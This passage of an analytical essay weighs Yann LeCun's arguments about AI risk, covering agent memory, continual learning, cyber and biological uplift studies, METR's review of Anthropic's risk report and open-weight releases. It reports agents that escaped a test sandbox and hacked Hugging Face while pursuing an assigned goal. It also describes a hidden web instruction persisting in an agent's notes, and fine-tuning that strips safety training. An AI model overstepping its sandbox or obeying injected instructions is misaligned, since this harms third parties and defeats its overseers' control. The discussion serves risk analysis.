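| External store | Files or a database outside the model | Until somebody deletes it | The agent, which writes and edits entries |
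| Learning during use | Weights that keep changing after release | Until later learning overwrites it | The system's own experience |

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) divides the memory of AI agents in roughly this way. LeCun has used a different division, based on the brain. In an undated interview clip, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he said that activity in the cortex fades within about 20 seconds, the hippocampus stores things like where the lifts are in a building you have just entered, and the synapses hold long-term memories. He said that a system needs something like the hippocampus to reason, and he called this working memory. (Psychologists usually use the term for only the few items a person can keep in mind at once.) He also allowed that a transformer's attention mechanism gives it a memory of sorts. In January 2024, he told TIME that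 humans and animals have a special piece of brain for working memory and "LLMs don't have that".

LeCun's Harvard slides describe persistent memory as "large-scale associative memories", stores from which a system can retrieve an item by its content. Of the four kinds in the table, this is closest to the external store, which agents now have. At Davos, in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he criticized such additions, saying that developers were trying to "bolt some warts on" to language models to make up for what they lack. His objection must be that the additions work badly, since his own design also has a separate memory module, which according to Meta AI keeps track of states of the world and their costs.

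### How an agent carries a job across sessions

Suppose an agent has to translate a company's accounting software into another programming language, a job that involves far more text than fits in its context window. A typical system of 2026 works like this:

1. At the start of a session, the program that runs the agent puts the instructions and the latest notes into the context window.
2. The program searches the external store for entries that resemble the current task and copies the best matches into the window.
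3. The agent works. When the window fills up, the program replaces the older text with a summary and keeps the full record in a file.
4. Before the session ends, the agent writes down what it decided, what it tried, what failed and what remains to be done.
5. From time to time, the agent tidies the store. It merges and deletes entries, and turns procedures that worked into written lessons or scripts.

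Systems differ mainly in what they store. *RecMem* (2026) describes systems that keep summaries, others that break conversations into individual facts, and others that link entries in a graph. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) covers agents that save whole procedures as programs they can run again.

*Externalise the Memory* (2026), a preregistered study, found that giving an embodied agent access to stored experience raised its score by 34 percentage points without changing its weights. The comparison registered in advance showed a smaller gain of 23 points.

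### How the notes go wrong

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) followed agents for longer and found that the benefit often wears off. The main test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Each agent worked through 400 steps and could inspect, revise and delete its own notes.

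| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without notes. GPT-5.5, the strongest solver, gained two points from its notes and then lost twelve.

To test whether bad experience was the cause, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved. When it condensed the solutions into lessons all at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it rewrote its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round. The fall from a perfect score exaggerates the damage, because the puzzles were ones the model had happened to get right. In ten repeated runs on a set of 33 puzzles, which give a fairer estimate,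 average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting.

Rewriting causes the trouble because each round loses some detail and the next starts from what is left. Zhang and colleagues found that the models grouped puzzles that only looked alike and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A note such as "check the totals first" may have been true of one kind of file, but the agent keeps applying it everywhere. Agents that could choose mostly kept the raw records of what had happened, and they solved twice as many puzzles as agents that had to summarise. But raw records grow without limit and become harder to search.

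Notes can also preserve an attack. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send invoices to a new address. If the agent copies the instruction into its notes, the attack can affect later sessions, after the page has left the context window. Xu and colleagues treat this as a basic risk of letting agents save untrusted text automatically.

### Why developers don't just keep training the model

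A more thorough solution would be to let the weights learn from each job. The difficulty is that the same weights serve many different skills. Training on a new task repeatedly adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on that task, L_new:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L_new(θ)

Here η is the size of the step. The formula has no term for older tasks, so a step that improves the model's accounting may ruin its French. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models, according to the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

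One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. Another, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to older tasks:

L = L_new + λ · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ estimates how important it was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty the model forgets, and with a strong one it can't learn much. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe a further problem, in which long training gradually makes a network worse at learning anything new. They point out that replaying all past experience, or giving each task its own model, only moves the difficulty into growing storage and computation. Nobody has a general solution yet.

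### Titans and nested learning

Google researchers have tried to confine the learning to one part of the system. *Titans* (2025) adds a small network to a transformer, and this network goes on training while the model reads, an approach called test-time training. For each piece of text, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory network M learns to return v when it receives k, by reducing the error

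‖M(k) − v‖²

Surprising text produces a large error and so changes the memory more, while a decay term slowly erases what is already there. The design could handle inputs of more than two million tokens. Its component named "persistent memory" is a set of parameters that stay fixed during use, which is nearly the opposite of what LeCun means by the term.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built a small version of Titans because Google had not published the code. In a test of predicting which film a person would choose next, the memory network raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, close to a standard recommendation model's 0.45. They then froze the transformer and let only the memory keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and more training slowly made it worse. They suspect that the memory,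 as it changed, became mismatched with the frozen transformer. The experiment was modest and used short pieces of text, but it tested learning during use more directly than tests of long inputs do.

Nested learning, a later Google proposal, makes different parts of the network change at different rates. The fast parts pick up new information but soon lose it, while the slow parts keep it longer. Behrouz and colleagues tested the resulting system, Hope, by having it learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model lost most of its gains when it had to learn both this way. Hope, with three extra levels of memory, did almost as well as the ordinary model had done when learning each language separately.

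A 1.3-billion-parameter Hope also averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a comparable transformer. But Hope scored 14.8% at retrieving particular entries hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, while the transformer scored 61.4%. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%. Like an agent's summaries, Hope's memory compresses earlier text and loses exact details.

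Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore want to combine the two approaches. An agent would learn quickly by keeping notes, and occasional training would move the useful parts into its weights, much as sleep is thought to consolidate human memories. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) proposes a similar system. The plan is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that it works over long periods of use.

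### Can notes replace learning?

Xu and colleagues call external memory an "engineering substitute" for learning. They compare an agent with notes to a physics student with a textbook. Beginners sort problems by visible features, such as a sloping plane, whereas physicists sort them by principle, such as the conservation of energy. Owning more textbooks doesn't teach a beginner to sort problems the way a physicist does.

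They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a job involves k basic ideas, and the agent has to know what happens when any two of them combine. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The agent has notes on n of them, and for the rest it has to reason from its notes, which gives the right answer in at most a share a of cases. Then

accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N) · a

One hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If a is 60% and the job requires 90% accuracy, the agent needs notes on at least three-quarters of the pairs, or more than 3,700. A model that learned the underlying rule in its weights might need far fewer examples, because the number would depend mainly on how complicated the rule is.

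But if *a* is already 90%, the formula doesn't require any notes on particular pairs, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The outcome then depends on how well the model reasons from what it reads, and the planning results suggest that the best models do this well when somebody can write the rules down. The proof also covers only the new skill and leaves out anything the extra training might damage. Xu and colleagues did not test it on a leading model, and the experiments they cite had mixed results. In one, agents that stored their reflections in weights did better than agents that stored them as text, especially on unfamiliar types of question. In others, retrieval worked better for learning facts.

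LeCun's side is right that the model itself learns nothing from its notes. But the model together with its files can improve, because the files can include programs that carry out much of a task. An agent that wrote and tested a useful program last week can run it again today without having become a better programmer. Saved files don't help with abilities that are hard to write down, such as judging which of ten findings matters most, and those were among the weaknesses Epoch found.

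### Which dangerous activities need learning

Many harmful tasks need no lasting memory, or only the kind that fits in a file, so a model without persistent memory may be able to do them if it can save and reread notes. Helping somebody make a weapon could take a single conversation, if the model already has the knowledge. An agent breaking into a computer network has to remember which machines it has reached, which passwords it has stolen and what it has already tried, but the techniques can come from its training. A fraud against thousands of people needs a record of what each victim has been told, and human fraudsters keep such records in files too.

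Learning matters more when the necessary skill is missing from the training data and hard to put into words. One example is running an unfamiliar laboratory process, where much of the skill lies in noticing when something looks slightly wrong. Another is staying ahead of defenders for years while they change their methods. A system trying to take control of important institutions would probably need both kinds of learning, and the decline that Zhang and colleagues measured suggests that today's agents would become less reliable if they worked alone for long enough. This supports LeCun's view of the most extreme scenarios, but the support is weaker than it looks because developers can train the next model on records of what earlier ones did, and the new model can use the old one's files.

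Fixed weights also have a safety advantage. Developers who test a model before release know that its weights will be the same a month later, and they can read or delete its notes. A model that kept learning could acquire a dangerous skill after the tests, or lose its training to refuse harmful requests. Giving language models the memory LeCun says they lack could therefore make them harder to control.

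## Whether dangerous capabilities require human-level intelligence

LeCun's danger premise is that only systems that can plan autonomously and are near or above human-level intelligence could cause a catastrophe. This could be false even if his capability premise is true and language models never reach human level. Models that keep garbling their own notes, relying on first attempts and misjudging which findings matter could still be dangerous if causing a catastrophe took only some human abilities.

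Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's low opinion of language models but thinks AI can be dangerous without human-level intelligence. According to The Decoder, he has argued for over a decade that language models imitate patterns in language without understanding cause and effect. After Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking abilities in April 2026, Marcus wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that asking whether the model was AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability in all areas) was a red herring, and that AI "doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm".

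When LeCun discusses AI catastrophe, he usually means human extinction or machines taking control. Many people who worry about AI would also count a pandemic that killed millions, or an attack that shut down a country's hospitals and power grid. His premise that dangerous capabilities require human-level intelligence is harder to defend for disasters of that size.

### Three routes to catastrophe

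AI could contribute to a catastrophe in at least three ways, and each requires different abilities.

| Route | What the AI system must be able to do | What it can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | Supply a skill that the attacker is missing | Goals of its own, and any skill the attacker already has |
| Loss of control | Pursue a course that people oppose, get past their controls and keep going once they notice | Physical skill, if it can do enough through computers |
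| Cumulative damage from mass deployment | Work well enough that people rely on it everywhere | Long-term planning, and any intention to do harm |

In cases of misuse, a person chooses the target, judges how the work is going and does whatever the model can't. An attack usually has several steps that must all succeed. If the steps are roughly independent, the chance of success is

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

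Suppose an attack requires four steps, and a group has a 90% chance of success at each of the first three but only a 1% chance at the fourth. Its overall chance is about 0.7%. A model that raises the chance at the fourth step to 50% brings the total to about 36%, even if it is useless for everything else. But if the model makes the first three steps certain and can't help with the fourth, the total rises only to 1%. So the danger depends on whether the model has the skill the group lacks, and a model can have that skill while being far below human level in general.

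Loss of control is the danger closest to the one LeCun has in mind. A system that works against people has to plan, adapt when they respond, and probably hide what it is doing. It has to do these things better when its opponents are more determined, so it is at least plausible that this kind of danger requires human-level intelligence.

Cumulative damage requires much less intelligence. If AI agents do ten million jobs a day and one in a million goes seriously wrong, there are ten serious accidents a day. Society can cope with separate accidents, as it does with car crashes, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses. An input that misleads one copy may mislead all of them at once, and a model that habitually makes the same programming mistake can put the same security flaw into thousands of programs. More intelligent systems would probably make fewer such mistakes, so this danger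 comes partly from a lack of intelligence. It is a far-fetched route to extinction, because people would notice the damage and could switch the systems off. LeCun's comparison with jet engines applies best to this route.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged governments to treat both the model and the speed at which AI's hacking abilities were growing as a national security risk.

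Sceptics suspected a marketing exercise. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a weakness in a program, called a vulnerability, and exploiting it. Exploiting a vulnerability means working out how to use it to make the program do something it shouldn't, such as run the attacker's own code.

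Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. One benchmark gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how much control the model gains from each. On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about equally good, but the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger.

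The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so the organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on older models. The security startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it.

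The gain in exploitation matters more for judging the danger than the gain in finding flaws. If older models were already good at finding flaws, exploitation was the step that limited attackers, and by the formula above, improving the weakest step raises the chance of success the most. Finding flaws also helps defenders, who can search their own code in parallel and repair it. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to fix vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

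Mythos Preview still had important limits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks that require a long chain of steps. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these simulations. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit. On another benchmark, which counts only attacks that a model completes from beginning to end, Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, 37%.

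People therefore still did much of the work. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested that the next phase of AI-powered cybersecurity might depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models and check their results. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted a person who found that the model needed less detailed instructions than earlier ones, which makes it usable by less skilled attackers. A need for human direction is a good reason to doubt that the model could take over a network on its own initiative, but it offers little reassurance about misuse, since a human attacker can direct the model.

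Attackers have already used AI. foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed AI-assisted hacking in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition describes real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Months later, the best public models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on none of the tasks Epoch gave them. A model can thus match leading experts in a dangerous skill while falling short of ordinary professionals at other work. This is strong evidence against the danger premise if "catastrophe" includes crippling attacks on essential services, but weak evidence about extinction, since hackers would struggle to kill everyone even with excellent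 tools.

### Can a model help someone make a biological weapon?

A disease can spread without further help from the attacker, so a single successful attack with a biological weapon could kill a very large number of people. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that building such a weapon is much harder than getting instructions for it, and that a language model will not help with the building. Researchers have since tested models on both tasks.

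Language models do very well on written questions. In April 2025, Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly and beat 94% of the experts.

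A model's own score doesn't show how much it helps a person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured this help in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert results. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' best performance.

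The results in a real laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman and colleagues, reports a randomised controlled trial run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material, using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without.

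This is the best evidence for LeCun's view, and its design is better suited to the question than a written test. But the percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

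The contrast between the two trials fits the formula for an attack with several steps. In mid-2025, language models could supply knowledge, but novices still failed at the manual work. Good advice might help a trained biologist more, since they have already mastered that work, but neither trial tested this. Newer models may also be better at coaching a beginner through a failed experiment, which would require skill at one kind of troubleshooting but not human-level general intelligence.

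Anthropic tightened its safeguards before the laboratory trial was complete. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. In one of its own trials, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Writing a good plan is easier than making a working weapon, but a company can't wait for proof that somebody has made one before deciding whether to release a model.

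Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar reason in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in its trials and had blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Amodei was defending the company's record and had a strong incentive to present it as responsible, though he also listed the safeguards among the measures that had cost Anthropic business.

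The biological evidence doesn't show that anyone could cause a pandemic with the help of a current model. But it doesn't support the danger premise either, because a lack of laboratory skill held the novices back, and an attacker can get that skill from training or from a colleague.

### The Hugging Face incident and LeCun's reply

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment during a test of their hacking ability and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. The breach was serious but did limited immediate damage. Booth writes that a breach like this could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

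LeCun told Fortune in an interview published on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, according to Forlini. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed them on human oversight and on "leaky and horribly designed" test environments, or sandboxes. He thinks many AI companies don't understand basic cybersecurity.

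He is right that the incident could happen without an AI system having malicious aims or wanting power. But the agents pursued their assigned goal by attacking a real company, which OpenAI had neither asked for nor wanted. Many researchers who warn about AI are worried about this behavior, in which a capable system pursues its assigned goal by means its developers would have forbidden.

LeCun's explanation also fits badly with his claim that language models are harmless because they can't truly plan. The agents had to find and use the leak in their sandbox, then break into another company's computers, which takes a series of steps that depend on one another. Hacking happens entirely in software, one of the two fields LeCun has exempted from his criticism. He might answer that the agents succeeded there through trial and error, but his exemption would still cover the field in which they did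 the damage.

The incident does support his more modest claim that failures of this kind are preventable. Better-designed sandboxes might well have stopped the agents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible. But that is a separate argument from the one about intelligence. If people's safety depends on sandboxes, companies have to build good ones every time, and LeCun says that many of them don't know how. According to Forlini, an OpenAI safety researcher also criticised the laboratories' grasp of cybersecurity that week, but called this weakness one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

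Anthropic at first explained its own incidents much as LeCun did. It wrote in a letter to Congress that cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz summarises, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. A test can be misconfigured and the model also misaligned, since a mistake in the setup may reveal how the model behaves when nothing stops it.

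Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, expects much worse incidents if the companies keep their present pace and don't give safety a higher priority. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck, and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. One limited breach can't confirm his forecast. But if he is right about competition, "preventable" is less reassuring than LeCun makes it sound.

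### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best support for LeCun on loss of control comes from an organisation that takes the danger seriously. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, a problem known as misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

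Independent evaluators assessed some of the world's strongest models and concluded that they probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. This conclusion strongly supports LeCun's argument. One of the main claims in Anthropic's report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that it would be hard for them to do serious harm unnoticed.

The review gives much less support to LeCun's other reassurances. Jurkovic and colleagues did not attribute the low risk mainly to safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. LeCun's claim that fine-tuning can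 prevent dangerous answers depends on the kind of training that METR did not want to rely on.

The review was also fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A simple formula shows why their conclusion applies to present models and doesn't set a permanent limit:

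risk = m · c · f

Here m is the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, c is the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stops it, and f is the chance that the safeguards then fail. METR's agreement rests mainly on c being low. Suppose, for illustration, that m is 5% and f is 50%. If c is 0.1%, the risk (m × c × f) is 0.0025%. If c rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk is 1.25%, which is 500 times as high. The review gives little reason to expect that m or f would fall enough to offset this increase.

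For c to stay low, something would have to hold back the relevant abilities. LeCun would say the architecture does, but that repeats the capability premise, which the review does not support. METR's own measurements are evidence against it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, they would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 between mid-July and early December 2026. Time horizons don't directly measure the ability to escape control, but an agent with a longer horizon can complete harder tasks without help, which is one of the abilities it would need to escape.

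LeCun expects any growth in these abilities to be gradual, and he said in Seoul that this rules out the sudden appearance of an AI that dominates humanity, according to 박. The record so far mostly supports him, since even Mythos Preview, which alarmed governments, was only about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. But Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and even gradual progress is a safeguard only if people can measure it.

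Measuring what models can do is becoming difficult. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. The model still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

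METR had faced a similar problem with an earlier report, in which Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research as very low. In its May 2026 review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because the model had been in use since February, and both METR's own tests and the absence of any reports of automated research suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. Such evidence arrives only after a model's release, which is too late if the model turns out to be dangerous.

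By November, METR was less sure how large the safety margin was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

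## The argument as a justification for releasing Llama's weights

While he worked at Meta, LeCun used his low opinion of language models to defend the company's decision to publish the weights of Llama, its family of language models, so that anyone could download, run and modify them. He reasoned that publishing the weights was safe because language models are far from human intelligence and give an attacker little information that a search engine wouldn't.

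LeCun gave US senators the first half of this argument in September 2023. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he wrote that even the most powerful AI systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence" and had only a limited ability to reason. He accepted that bad actors would use AI, but his examples were phishing scams and misinformation.

LeCun made the second half of the argument four months later, when TIME asked how he could be sure that open models wouldn't help people do serious harm. He cited a new report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on whether language models make it easier to plan a biological attack. "It doesn't," he said, because the models repeat public data, "which means you can get it from Google". RAND's researchers had found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model. That was fair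 evidence against a large effect in 2023, but the study had few teams and wasn't evidence about later models.

Even when every fact is public, a model can reduce the time and skill an attacker needs by finding the relevant facts and applying them to a particular problem. At the Senate hearing, LeCun advised against using language models for defence, saying they retrieve old plans instead of making new ones. Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University, replied that people underestimate how much real military planning depends on retrieving knowledge and discussing it. Planning a crime presumably also depends on retrieving and discussing knowledge more than people think.

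LeCun did not argue for releasing every model. "This doesn't mean that every model can or should be open," he said, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He went on to talk about business, describing companies that sell proprietary products built on an open base. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what he was proposing, LeCun said that some people think future AI will be too dangerous to make accessible, but that openness was the way to make it safe. TIME asked whether Meta's approach would still be appropriate as its systems neared human-level intelligence. "The first-order answer is yes," he replied. He did not say on either occasion how capable a model would have to be before its developer should keep the weights private.

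### What a company gives up by publishing weights

When people use a model that runs on a company's computers, the company can record their requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and withdraw the model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, pointed out at the hearing that OpenAI could set rules for ChatGPT in this way, and that developers in China could not use it. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control.

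A company can't recall weights once it has published them. Meta gave the first Llama, released in February 2023, only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on a public forum, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to take them down but could not retrieve the copies. When LeCun told the senators how carefully Meta had vetted the people who could download the model, he did not mention the leak.

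The company also can't see what people do with the model, because someone who runs it at home sends no requests to Meta. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running an open model with 816 billion parameters on two Apple desktop computers.

Finally, users can undo the safety training. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen and colleagues did this with a single graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards, the largest Llama 2 chat model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

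### Marginal risk

A model that nobody can control may still be useless to an attacker. The important quantity is the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway:

M = H(weights published) − H(weights not published)

H is the expected harm in each case. The second term isn't zero, because attackers can already use search engines, closed models and other companies' open models. LeCun's remark about Google amounts to a claim that M was close to zero for the models of early 2024. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined such claims in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

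Both terms change as AI improves. The numbers below are invented to show how.

| Release | Attacker's chance of success without it | Chance with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak model | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 points |
| A strong model, the first of its kind | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| The same strong model, after a rival has published a better one | 12% | 12% | None |

Developers have to measure the marginal risk again for each generation, because a study of one release doesn't show how dangerous the next will be. Anthropic, which sells closed models, proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It says whether open models add risk should emerge from such tests "rather than be decided in advance".

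The third row favours companies that publish late. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, behind two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 from July and GLM-5.3 from August. Someone looking for a capable model to misuse could have downloaded a better one months earlier. But if many companies each publish a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully say that its release added little, even though together the releases raise the attacker's chance from 1% to 12%. A model's risk can also grow after its release, as people find better tools and training methods for it, and by then its developer can't take it back.

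### The critics and the record of misuse

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the Llama leak. They thought Meta should have expected the weights to spread, and asked how it had assessed the risks. They were worried about fraud, spam, malware and harassment. In one example, Llama would write a message pretending to be somebody's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. A fraudster can write one such message without help, so the model is more useful to someone who wants to send a different message to each of 100,000 people.

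LeCun's public replies mostly addressed a different fear. He wrote on social media that people were panicking about AI risk only because of the myth of a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent system dooms humanity as soon as somebody turns it on. The journalist Robert Wright (2024), in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, called this "preposterously misleading". Many critics of open models were worried about people using AI to make a bioweapon, crash the financial system or blind a superpower's satellites, none of which requires a hard take-off. Wright also thought that very persuasive models could recruit people into violent groups. He said he was undecided about open models but wanted a serious debate about regulating them. The senators' letter shows that Wright was right that LeCun had misdescribed his opponents.

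LeCun's better reply was that open language models had existed for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". Some harm had occurred by then, though on a small scale. In July 2023, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals and apparently built on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. When SlashNext asked it for a fraudulent business email, it wrote a convincing one.

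Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, worried that the Chinese military and intelligence services would benefit from open models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said this violated its terms, which prohibited military use, but it couldn't take the model back. The damage from open image generators is clearer, since people have used them to make sexual images of children. These are serious abuses, but there is no known case of an open language model causing a catastrophe.

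The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can monitor how people use open models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to hack about thirty organisations. Anthropic found out because the requests went through its systems, and it closed the accounts. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, the victims might have noticed the break-ins without learning that AI was involved. The case also shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse, and attackers may prefer closed models while those are the most capable.

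### Would LeCun's other arguments hold for a dangerous model?

LeCun also defends open models with arguments that don't depend on the models being weak. He cares most about concentration of power. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he told the senators that a system holding all human knowledge "cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous". He also told TIME that a company on the American West Coast can't train an assistant that knows every language and culture, just as it could not have written Wikipedia, and that people elsewhere will help only if the platform is open. Wright, otherwise a critic, thought the argument about power was "pretty strong".

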